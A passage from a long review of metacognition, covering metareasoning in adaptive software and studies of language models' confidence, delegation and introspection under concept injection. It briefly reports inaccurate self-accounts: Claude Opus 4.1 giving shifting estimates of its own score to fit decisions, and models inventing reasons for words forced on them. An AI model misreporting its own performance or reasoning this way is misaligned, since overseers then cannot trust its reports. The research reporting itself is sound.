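| Middle | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Quietest | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

All three ways of switching beat both planners on every day. On the busiest day, the simple switcher gained 0.30 over the careful planner, and the better version of HYPEZON gained another 0.19. On the quietest day, with a fifth as much traffic, the simple switcher's fixed rule was enough, and HYPEZON's more elaborate adjustments did worse.

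HYPEZON also did worse when it ran in every cycle, probably because it reacted to brief changes and switched planners too readily. It did even worse when it ran too seldom. In further tests on the busiest day, the score fell to 0.43 when it ran every 10 cycles and to 0.25 when it ran every 15, which is worse than using either planner alone without HYPEZON.

### When monitoring is worth its cost

In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way to decide whether a system should think further before it acts. They defined the value of a computation by what it does for the system's choice of action:

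value of computation = expected payoff of the action chosen afterwards − expected payoff of the action the system would choose now − cost of the computation

A system should carry out a computation only if this value is positive. As with further judgments of confidence, a computation that cannot change the choice of action has no benefit. Russell and Wefald made the estimate quick to compute by considering one computation at a time, as if the system had to act immediately afterwards. This shortcut can miss useful computations. For example, if two checks would change a decision only in combination, each seems to have no value when considered alone.

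Suppose a server can use strategy A or strategy B, and calm and busy periods are equally common.

| Strategy | Payoff in calm periods | Payoff in busy periods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

A server that has to choose one strategy for good should choose A, which averages 7. A server with a detector can use A when the detector indicates a calm period and B when it indicates a busy one. If the detector is right with probability q, the server averages 10q + 6(1 − q) in calm periods and 7q + 4(1 − q) in busy ones. Overall, it averages

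5 + 3.5q

If running the detector reduces the server's yield by 0.5, switching beats always using A only when 4.5 + 3.5q is more than 7, so q must be above about 0.71. A detector that is right 65 per cent of the time carries information, and following it would yield 7.275 before the reduction. After the reduction, the yield is 6.775, so the server would do better always using A.

Now suppose the detector's accuracy varies. Half the time it is right in 90 per cent of cases, and the other half it is no better than a coin toss, perhaps because a sensor overheats. Calm and busy periods remain equally common whether the detector is accurate or not.

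| Server | Detector reliable | Detector unreliable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always runs the detector and follows it | 7.65 | 6.25 | 6.95 |
| Runs the detector only when it is reliable and otherwise uses A | 7.65 | 7 | 7.325 |

Running the detector has a value of 0.65 when it is reliable and −0.75 when it is not. Of that 0.75 loss, 0.5 is the penalty for running it, and 0.25 comes from following a coin toss instead of using A.

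The server in the last row has a further level that tracks how reliable the detector is. It gains 0.375 over the server that always runs the detector. But a designer who knew that the detector was right only 70 per cent of the time on average would leave the detector out and always use A, so the fairer comparison is with the 7 that always using A gives. The further level is worth adding if its overhead is less than 0.325.

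It would be useless if the detector's accuracy never changed. The server should always run a detector that is constantly 90 per cent accurate, and the designer should remove one that is constantly 50 per cent accurate. The third agent in the boiling-point example likewise benefited only because its reliability varied.

### Deciding how to decide

The further level also needs some way of telling when the detector is reliable, and this may be unreliable too. Checking it could require another level in the server, and another above that. The economist Barton Lipman examined this regress in a 1991 paper, *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* Working out the best use of limited time and ability itself takes time and ability, though economists often assume that people make the best use of both. An agent that had to justify every choice of method before acting might therefore never act.

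Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, one can still describe such an agent consistently. The description treats every way of deciding how to decide as an option in one large choice, and the agent picks the best one. This helps economists who want to model limited agents, but it doesn't give a program a practical way to find the best option.

Engineers stop the regress by setting part of the system themselves. The cameras learn which strategy to use, but people chose their learning method and the value of α. HYPEZON adjusts how the website plans, but Ghahremani and Giese decided that its outer loop should run every five cycles.

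In the server example, adding yet another level would help little. Suppose the further level is right 90 per cent of the time about whether the detector is reliable. The server then averages 7.255, before any deduction for running that level. If the further level were always right, the average would be 7.325, so another level that decided when to trust it could add at most 0.07. If running the extra level lowered the average by more than that, the designer should leave it out, even though the level below is sometimes wrong.

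The possible gain does not always shrink so quickly. HYPEZON's score on the busiest day fell from 1 to 0.43 when the interval changed from 5 cycles to 10, so a further level that could learn a good interval might help a lot on an unfamiliar website. The regress is therefore not a general argument against adding a level. A designer has to estimate how much performance the current fixed settings lose and compare that with the overhead of adjusting them automatically.

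A later design by Peter Lewis and Stefan Sarkadi is similarly selective. Esterle, Dutt and colleagues (2023), in *Self-awareness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe it as a set of eight processes, of which engineers can include some, all or none. One process checks whether the system's goals still serve their purpose, and another checks whether the system could learn in a different way. Esterle and colleagues also warn that self-awareness uses energy and computing resources, so designers should apply it judiciously.

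### Is this only adaptive control?

Control engineers could object that meta-self-awareness is a new name for something old. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as conditions change, as when an autopilot responds differently at high and low speeds. *Learning to be Different* describes the cameras' task as online algorithm selection, which computer scientists study without referring to a self.

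The researchers who developed the cameras also classified the method inconsistently. The handbook lists the bandit methods as meta-self-awareness, while *Self-aware camera networks* classifies the choice of strategy as self-expression.

Ghahremani and Giese reply that adaptive control usually adjusts a controller's parameters, while a meta-self-aware system can make deeper changes to the lower level, such as replacing its planner. This is only a difference of degree, because control engineers also build supervisors that switch between whole controllers.

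It is more convincing to accept the similarity and say that some adaptive controllers have metacognition too. Nelson and Narens based part of their framework on Conant and Ashby's theorem, which is about regulators of every kind, so their account of metacognition already draws on control theory. The newer vocabulary is still useful because it prompts designers to ask which kinds of knowledge a system needs and whether each justifies the resources it uses.

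Some of these systems fit the definition of metacognition better than others. HYPEZON chooses how to plan, and the cloud system chooses how to model its services, so both regulate a process of reasoning or learning. A camera's strategy determines which other cameras it invites to an auction, which is closer to ordinary behaviour. The camera would be a clearer case of metacognition if it chose between two ways of learning which cameras are its neighbours.

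None of these systems needs a concept of self to make these choices. Esterle and colleagues say that engineers can often build self-awareness by directing an existing algorithm at some aspect of the system itself, and that this implies nothing about subjective experience. A camera using softmax needs only six running averages to choose its strategy. These averages describe the camera's own past results, but the calculation doesn't depend on whose results they are.

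## Language models that must decide whether they know the answer

An engineer can read the averages behind a smart camera's choice of strategy, but a large language model has no such averages to read. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its knowledge is spread across billions of numbers set during training. If someone asks it for the boiling point of an obscure liquid, it can produce a plausible figure whether or not it ever learned the right one, like the first agent in the boiling-point example. To decline such questions sensibly, it needs some internal sign that separates remembered figures from invented ones.

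### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers look for this sign in four places. The most direct is the probability the model computes for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, it might give the options A to D probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, or of 40, 30, 20 and 10. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is 0.24 bits in the first case and 1.85 bits in the second. If all four options were equally likely, it would be 2 bits. Free-form answers are harder to assess, because different wordings of the same answer split the probability.

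Researchers can also ask a model the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. This works even when a company doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, but it takes ten times the computation, and a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it every time.

A third method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model's answer will be right. The probe's input is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. If the probe succeeds, the activations must contain information about whether the answer will be right, but the model itself may not use that information.

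Researchers can ask a model how confident it is. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu and colleagues, describes a study in which over 75 per cent of the confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. The review also reports M-ratios (meta-d′ divided by d′) of about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities. These figures come from different models and questions, so how confidence was measured may explain only part of the difference.

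*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave early evidence that models have a usable sign of whether they know an answer. It reported that models can predict better than chance which questions they will answer correctly, as Wang (2026) notes in *MIRROR*.

### Sensitivity in recent models

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong, like Ana, who reported 70 per cent confidence every time. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) therefore measured sensitivity. The models read short invented case histories, decided whether each patient had probable Alzheimer-type disease or depression that was impairing their thinking, and stated their confidence. Nazzal varied the strength of the evidence and whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Of 135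 trials, 108 had a correct answer.

OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano got 93.5 per cent of these right, with an average confidence of about 78 per cent. Its AUROC2 was 0.876, well above chance (0.5). But its M-ratio was only 0.31, which means it was much worse at telling when it was wrong than an observer this good at telling the two illnesses apart should be.

Five of the model's seven errors were in moderately clear Alzheimer's cases that also contained signs of depression. On these cases, it was right 44 per cent of the time but 73 per cent confident. Its confidence fell when information was missing but not when information conflicted.

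| Model | Right answers | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 93.5% | 0.876 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 0.786 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 0.644 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | Undefined |

Nazzal concludes that newer or stronger models don't necessarily have better sensitivity. That may be true, but gpt-4.1-mini made only four errors and gpt-5 only six, so one or two different answers could change their order. Sensitivity is undefined for gpt-5.5 because it made no errors, so testing such models will require harder cases.

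According to Liu and colleagues' review, larger models generally have better metacognition, but in one study of digit-manipulation tasks, long written reasoning made models more accurate and less able to tell when they were wrong. In another study, the M-ratio and a measure similar to AUROC2 ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders.

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models with 36 people, but their confidence score measures calibration, not sensitivity. They sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence, average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and subtract that average from 1. Ana would get a perfect score. In a separate task, the model answers a question and then says whether it knows how to solve it. It earns a point for saying yes after a right answer or no after a wrong one. This score comes closer to measuring sensitivity, but a model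 that gets 10 per cent of the questions right can score 90 per cent by always saying no.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 66.1 out of 100. The lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18 per cent on metacognition and 51 per cent on self-awareness. The second figure probably exaggerates the gap, because the comparison included only two of the self-awareness tasks, and Li and colleagues set the human score at 100 per cent for one of them, recognizing one's own writing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may differ for newer ones.

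### Games that reward knowing what one knows

Another weakness of stated confidence is that a model could imitate the way people in its training data describe how sure they feel, without consulting anything inside itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoided this problem by having models act on their confidence, much as Hampton's monkeys did when they declined a memory test.

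Ackerman first gave each model a baseline test to find out which questions it could answer. In the Delegate Game, the model then saw such questions again and answered each one or passed it to a teammate. The goal was for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt included a record of 50 other questions, which listed the model's answers and whether the teammate had been right. The record usually did not show whether the model had been right, so the model could use it to estimate the teammate's ability but had to judge its own in some other way.

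The questions were 447 difficult science problems and 500 obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Ackerman tested 17 models from six companies, all released between early 2024 and August 2025. They included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, Grok 3 and several versions of Gemini.

A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore calculated how closely a model's decisions followed its baseline results after allowing for other signs of difficulty. These included the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for the science problems, people's difficulty ratings. For some models, he also allowed for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

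Many models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Even a signal this weak can improve a team's results if the model uses it well. Suppose a model and its teammate each get half the questions right, independently of each other, and the model delegates half. With a correlation of 0.3, the model delegates 65 per cent of the questions it would get wrong and 35 per cent of those it would get right. Out of 100 questions, the model answers 32.5 correctly and the teammate another 25, so the team averages 57.5 correct answers, compared with 50 for either alone.

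A model with no knowledge of its own confidence could still compare its overall ability with its teammate's and leave every question to the better of the two. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat this policy, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Most teams did substantially worse than it.

Part of the trouble was that token probabilities, for the models that reveal them, were only a poor to moderate guide to which answers were right. When Ackerman compared decisions with the entropy of these probabilities instead of with correctness, the correlation rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model, so some models seem to use their uncertainty better than their baseline results suggest. Some models were also reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others relied on misleading cues, and several were more likely to delegate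 questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

The explanations Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave for its decisions show why Ackerman didn't rely on self-reports. In one, the model put its score on the earlier questions at 22 per cent, and in another at 64 per cent, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make.

The model might also make sensible decisions without any monitoring if possible answers compete with the option to delegate when it chooses its next token. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first outputs only its decision, then sees the question again if it chose to answer. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

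The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows which answer it would give. Ackerman showed the model a question from the baseline test, told it that its earlier answer was wrong, and asked for a different one without showing it the earlier answer. A model may change its answer because the prompt is different, so in a control version he told it that its answer had been lost. If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers in the control and 55 per cent in the game, its score is the 35-point increase divided by the largest possible increase, 80 points, which gives 0.44.

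The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman also checked whether they were choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Still, models were more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of. A person who could foresee their own answers would be more likely to change the firm ones, since those are the easiest to foresee and avoid.

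### Knowing oneself or knowing the questions

Ackerman acknowledges that his controls may have missed some signs of difficulty. A question about a minor footballer of the 1970s looks hard to anyone, so a model may delegate it because such questions are usually hard, without using any information about its own memory. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimates how much of the success in predicting models' errors comes from the question alone. It finds that a model's awareness of itself accounts for much less of that success than earlier work had suggested.

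A second model provides a stricter control. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from one's training data alone. A model with such access to its own knowledge should predict its own successes better than another model can with the same evidence. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions each of them would get right on a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did. Qwen might have known more of the answers, so a second test withheld the answers that the models had given. In that test, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself.

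This does not necessarily contradict Ackerman's results, because the test is insensitive when models find the same questions hard. Suppose two models get the same 60 of 100 questions right and the same 20 wrong, and each gets 10 of the remaining 20 right. A predictor that knows which questions are easy or hard for both, and guesses on the other 20, will be right about 90 times in 100. Perfect self-knowledge could add only 10 more correct predictions. Experimenters would be more likely to detect self-knowledge with questions on which the models disagree.

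Models can also learn about their abilities from a record of past results. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports how well 26 open vision-language models predicted their own accuracy at various visual skills. The records contained 15 questions per skill.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's judgment, with no record | 22.0 |
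| The model's judgment, with its past answers | 18.8 |
| The model's judgment, with its past answers and whether each was right | 12.3 |
| The accuracy in the record, copied as the prediction | 8.7 |
| The accuracy in the record, adjusted towards other models' average | 5.8 |

The record nearly halved the models' error, but copying the accuracy it contained would have reduced the error further. Another model can use such a record too. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which concerns behaviour rather than knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models' behaviour from their records better than those models predicted their own from the same records (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19).

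A model can rely on cues and still have metacognition, since people's feeling of knowing also depends partly on cues such as familiarity. But if an outside predictor predicts just as well whether the model knows the answer, an engineer can use it instead of the model's own judgment.

### Monitoring without control, and control without monitoring

An accurate sense of knowing is useless if it doesn't affect what a model does. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) distinguishes this failure from the opposite one, in which a model follows a blanket policy, such as declining every fifth question, regardless of which answers are likely to be wrong.

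Wang tested whether 16 models act on what they know about their strengths. Each model first answered questions in eight domains, which identified its weak ones. It then worked on two-part tasks that each combined two domains. Wang counted a confident failure when a model went ahead by itself on a part in a weak domain and got it wrong.

The models failed in this way on 60 per cent of such parts. Giving them their own calibration scores made no significant difference, although the third boiling-point agent used this kind of information to double-check its dates. An outside program that used the scores to control when a model could proceed cut the rate to 14 per cent. Wang also reports a smaller reduction, from about 562 to 214 silent failures per 1,000 tasks.

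Wang concludes that the way to make such systems safer is outside control, not better self-knowledge. The experiment is better evidence for outside control than against better self-knowledge. Passing a question on never counts as a failure, so a program that blocked every answer would reduce the failure rate to zero. A fair judgment of the outside program would also require knowing how many right answers it blocked.

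The models' self-knowledge was also poor for tasks that combined two skills. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time in each of two domains will get both parts right only 64 per cent of the time if its errors are independent. On 112 such tasks, every model had an average confidence above 73 per cent but got fewer than 54 per cent right.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) describes the reverse problem in open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The confidence these models stated while solving mathematical problems did not reflect their mistakes. When researchers inserted an expression of low confidence after a mistake, the models could go back and repair it. But they also went back when the same doubt was inserted after correct work, and their results became much worse. The models can act on doubt, but they can't tell when it is justified. They may be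 unable to check the mathematics, or they may have internal signs of uncertainty that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Probes can help when a model fails to use its own signals. Liu and colleagues' review describes a probe that improved decisions about when to use a tool, but a separate program had to read the signal and intervene. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code around a model its harness. The harness can then serve as the meta level, so that the model and harness together have monitoring and control, even if the model alone does not.

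The outside signal doesn't have to be very accurate. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes a system that turns mathematical word problems into equations and calls on a more powerful model when rules indicate an error. Fewer than half of these warnings were correct, yet the system solved about 88 per cent of the problems. A false alarm only led to an unnecessary second attempt. But even a highly accurate warning may not help a system that has no better answer. Shakarian finds that researchers have made the most progress on detecting errors and have done very little on how a system should allocate its mental effort.

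### Training a model to judge its own confidence

Wang cites work by Schmied and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to partly close the gap between knowing and doing. Liu and colleagues' review describes a method by Park and colleagues that brings what a model says about its knowledge closer to what it knows.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, two of whom also wrote the review, trained models to report their uncertainty faithfully. If a model gives the same answer in six out of ten attempts, it should report about 60 per cent confidence, whether or not the answer is right. During training, the model answers each question several times and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. The researchers calculate F, the share of sentences whose scores are close enough to the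 model's actual consistency. The model also predicts this share, and the accuracy of its prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours attempts that earn more than the average reward. Here, if an attempt's reward for faithful confidence is above average, the researchers multiply the excess by 1 + Z. Suppose two attempts are both 0.2 above average and F is 0.8 for each. If the model predicts an F of 0.8 for the first, Z is 1 and the excess becomes 0.40. If it predicts 0.3 for the second, Z is 0.75 and the excess becomes 0.35. The model therefore learns most from attempts in which it reported its confidence faithfully and accurately predicted how faithful that report was.

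The researchers trained the models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten sets of questions, including mathematics. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 0.84 with metacognitive feedback. Qwen3 8B started at 0.54, fell to 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and reached 0.83 with metacognitive feedback. With the feedback, both scored higher than much larger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70 with a prompt designed to encourage faithful reporting. Accuracy was about the same with either training method.

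These results suggest that an extra level of judgment can be useful in training. But 1 + Z is never less than 1 and is usually close to 2, so the feedback also makes the rewards larger. Testing whether the self-judgments themselves helped would require comparing them with a constant multiplier of similar size.

The models also helped choose their own training questions. Before training, each model rated how well its wording matched its confidence on many questions, and the researchers trained it on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. With this selection, Qwen3 8B reached a faithfulness of 0.83 and an accuracy of 57 per cent, compared with 0.76 and 23 per cent when the questions were random.

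A model can report its confidence faithfully and still be wrong. By this standard, a model that repeats the same false date in all ten attempts should report 100 per cent confidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that their training may help models abstain when they should, but their faithfulness score measures what a model reports, not whether it makes better decisions.

### Third-order judgment

When a model in this training predicts F, it judges its own confidence ratings. This is close to a third-order judgment, but not quite one, because F compares the ratings with the model's consistency instead of with the truth. Liu and colleagues found that the predictions became more accurate as training progressed, so models can improve at this kind of judgment.

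The experiments with people instead tested whether a further judgment reveals anything about an answer that the confidence rating left out. In their July 2026 review, Liu and colleagues still list "meta-metacognition" in language models among directions for future research.

Experimenters could adapt the test that Recht and colleagues gave to people, but a good result might again mean only that the model was reading a single signal more finely. This is a particular risk with language models because, when most of their ratings fall on three values, almost any follow-up question can separate answers that received the same rating. Experimenters would therefore need to compare the follow-up question with a more detailed confidence scale, as Zheng and colleagues did with people.

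## Language models asked to report their own internal states

Experimenters can check a model's confidence against the right answers, but they have no such check for a statement like "I was just thinking about the sea", which a model could imitate from its training data. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by putting a known state into a model and then asking the model about it. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls this method concept injection.

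### Putting a thought into a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer reads and adds to a long list of activations for every token. Experimenters can change these numbers while the model runs. Lindsey's main experiment has four steps:

1. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it answers. He then subtracts the average activations for many other words. The remainder is a concept vector, a pattern specific to bread.
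2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, he adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at the same layer, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answers.
4. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for bread and (1, 2, 1) for the average word. Subtracting the second from the first gives the concept vector (1, 3, 0), and at a strength of 2 Lindsey would add (2, 6, 0). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

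The prompt is identical on every trial, so a model that only imitated people talking about their thoughts would answer "yes" equally often with and without an injection. If a model answers "yes" more often with an injection, the injection must have caused the difference.

A correct answer about an internal state isn't necessarily introspective. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while pushing it to say "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then complete the sentence with "love" because of the push. It had no information about its own state before the word came out. Lindsey therefore asks a yes-or-no question and counts a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept.

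Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. This dependence must not run through text the model has already written, since anyone could read that text. The model must also represent the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", before or while reporting it. Lindsey acknowledges that his evidence for this last criterion is only indirect.

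### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, of which Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. When he injected a concept about two-thirds of the way through the layers at a suitable strength, these two detected and correctly named it on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine claimed to detect one.

A "yes" from such a model is much more reliable than a "no". Suppose it says "yes" on 20 of 100 trials with an injection and on none of 100 trials without one. All 20 "yes" answers are correct, but only 100 of the 180 "no" answers (56 per cent) are.

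Weak injections often had no effect, and very strong ones produced garbled text. Sometimes the model denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied having any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

The vectors do not seem to make the model more likely to say "yes" to everything. When Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", it gave no more "yes" answers than before. He also tested whether the model says "yes" because that lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. The prompt invited the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without saying "yes". Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18 per cent of trials.

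In another experiment, he injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept when he asked what word they were thinking about, and still copy the sentence exactly when he asked them to repeat it instead, so they were not simply mistaking the injection for text.

Lindsey also forced the model to reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced reply, it more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare its output with a record of what it was about to say, even though nobody had asked it to look for injections.

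To test whether models can control their internal states, Lindsey told them to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums. Their activations resembled the vector representing aquariums more than when he told them not to think about aquariums, although even then the resemblance was usually above its normal level. He notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

### Detection that models keep out of their answers

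Other researchers soon repeated the main experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials, of which Qwen had 30 and Llama 50. They named the right concept much less often, in at most 14 per cent of answers for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama.

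Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects a disturbance injected into its internal activity. Some internal features, called gates, are most active when there is no disturbance, and they push the answer towards "no". A very large number of other features each respond weakly to a disturbance in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". When the researchers returned the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

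Macar and colleagues also checked whether some concept vectors simply point in a direction that favours "yes". If so, the opposite of a vector that triggers detection should not trigger it. They subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the result in both directions. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions triggered detection 23 per cent of the time, so a single "yes" direction can't fully explain detection.

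Gemma could not detect injections before its final stages of training. The earlier version reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers randomised which answer in each pair was labelled "better", the training no longer produced the ability.

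A model's answer can leave out information that its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could rely only on stored results of its earlier processing. The model almost always answered "no". The researchers then translated each layer's activations into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

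Three different changes brought out much more of this ability.

| Model | Change | Detection before | Detection after | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | A document explaining how a model could access its earlier processing | 0.3% | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with a weaker injection | Removing the activation pattern behind refusals | 10.8% | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuning on examples of injections | 7.9% | 95.5% | 0% |

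The second change probably worked because models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. The effect of the first is harder to interpret. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text helped Qwen more than the explanation did, and the explanation lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75 to 38 per cent. If the explanation simply taught models where to look, its effects should not have been so mixed.

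In the third result, *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025), seven models were trained to detect concept vectors for 500 concepts and tested on 121 new ones. The best model also named the right concept 71 per cent of the time. But when Rivera and Africa calculated the vectors by methods that gave very different directions from those used in training, Gemma 2 9B detected fewer than 10 per cent of them. Training also lowered that model's score on a test of school mathematics from 83 to 13 per cent.

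### Access to a thought or a sense that something is wrong

When a model detects and names an injected thought such as "bread", it might have access to the thought itself, or it might register only that something is unusual and get the word some other way. Lederman and Mahowald argue for the second explanation.

Their main evidence comes from the models' wrong guesses. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should resemble it, as "cake" resembles "bread". Instead, the models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things.

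Three further experiments separated detecting a thought from naming it:

- When the researchers put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 18 percentage points, but its detection rate by only up to 11.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
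- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer. Right ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the layers tested.

On this account, the injection first causes a general signal that something is wrong. It also keeps making the model more likely to use words about bread, and if the injection is strong enough, the model eventually names the right concept. The model would then be inferring what it detected, much as Carruthers thinks people interpret themselves instead of observing their thoughts. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, likewise concludes from earlier work that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it.

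Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They gave their model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected earlier. With the most favourable prompt, the model's activations near the last layer indicated the correct concept almost every time when it was "programming", 89 per cent of the time when it was "death", and never when it was "cats" or "bread". Overall, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification and zero for guessing.

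Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injection can persist and favour one concept without the model recognizing them as an injected thought. A person who has just seen a film about sharks may pick "shark" from a list without knowing why. This reply is plausible, and choosing from a list can't rule it out. The evidence would be stronger if a model, without first naming the concept, could answer a question whose answer the injected thought doesn't itself prompt, such as whether the concept's name has more than five letters.

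A second dispute is over what a model detects when it reports an injected thought. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could choose "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, they could not reliably distinguish altered prompts from altered activations.

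In Lederman and Mahowald's controls, Qwen also accepted some odd claims. In one of the settings where it detected injections well, it claimed on 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and on 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than this at the same setting, so a readiness to accept odd claims explains only part of the effect.

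Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them. They either set random entries to zero (dropout) or added random numbers (noise), neither of which represents a concept. All eight models could identify the disturbed sentence, most with perfect accuracy. Under the same disturbance, they also correctly answered other questions, such as which sentence was about animals, so they weren't just picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

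Two of the models, including Qwen3-32B, could to some extent tell dropout from noise without any examples, and they did so better as the disturbance grew stronger. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the two names with unrelated labels such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". So although Qwen3-32B could not tell an injection from a strange prompt, it did have some information about what kind of disturbance it had undergone. This is difficult to explain if the model has only a single, general signal that something is wrong.

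A disturbance may be easy to detect, though. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's processing of one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98 per cent of the time, while the model itself answered at chance, 11 per cent. By the end of its basic training, the probe was right 99 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent. The probe even reached 37 per cent in an untrained network with random weights.

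An injection leaves an obvious trace, so a model can report it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. Still, the trace was there long before the model could report it, and something in training taught the model to use it.

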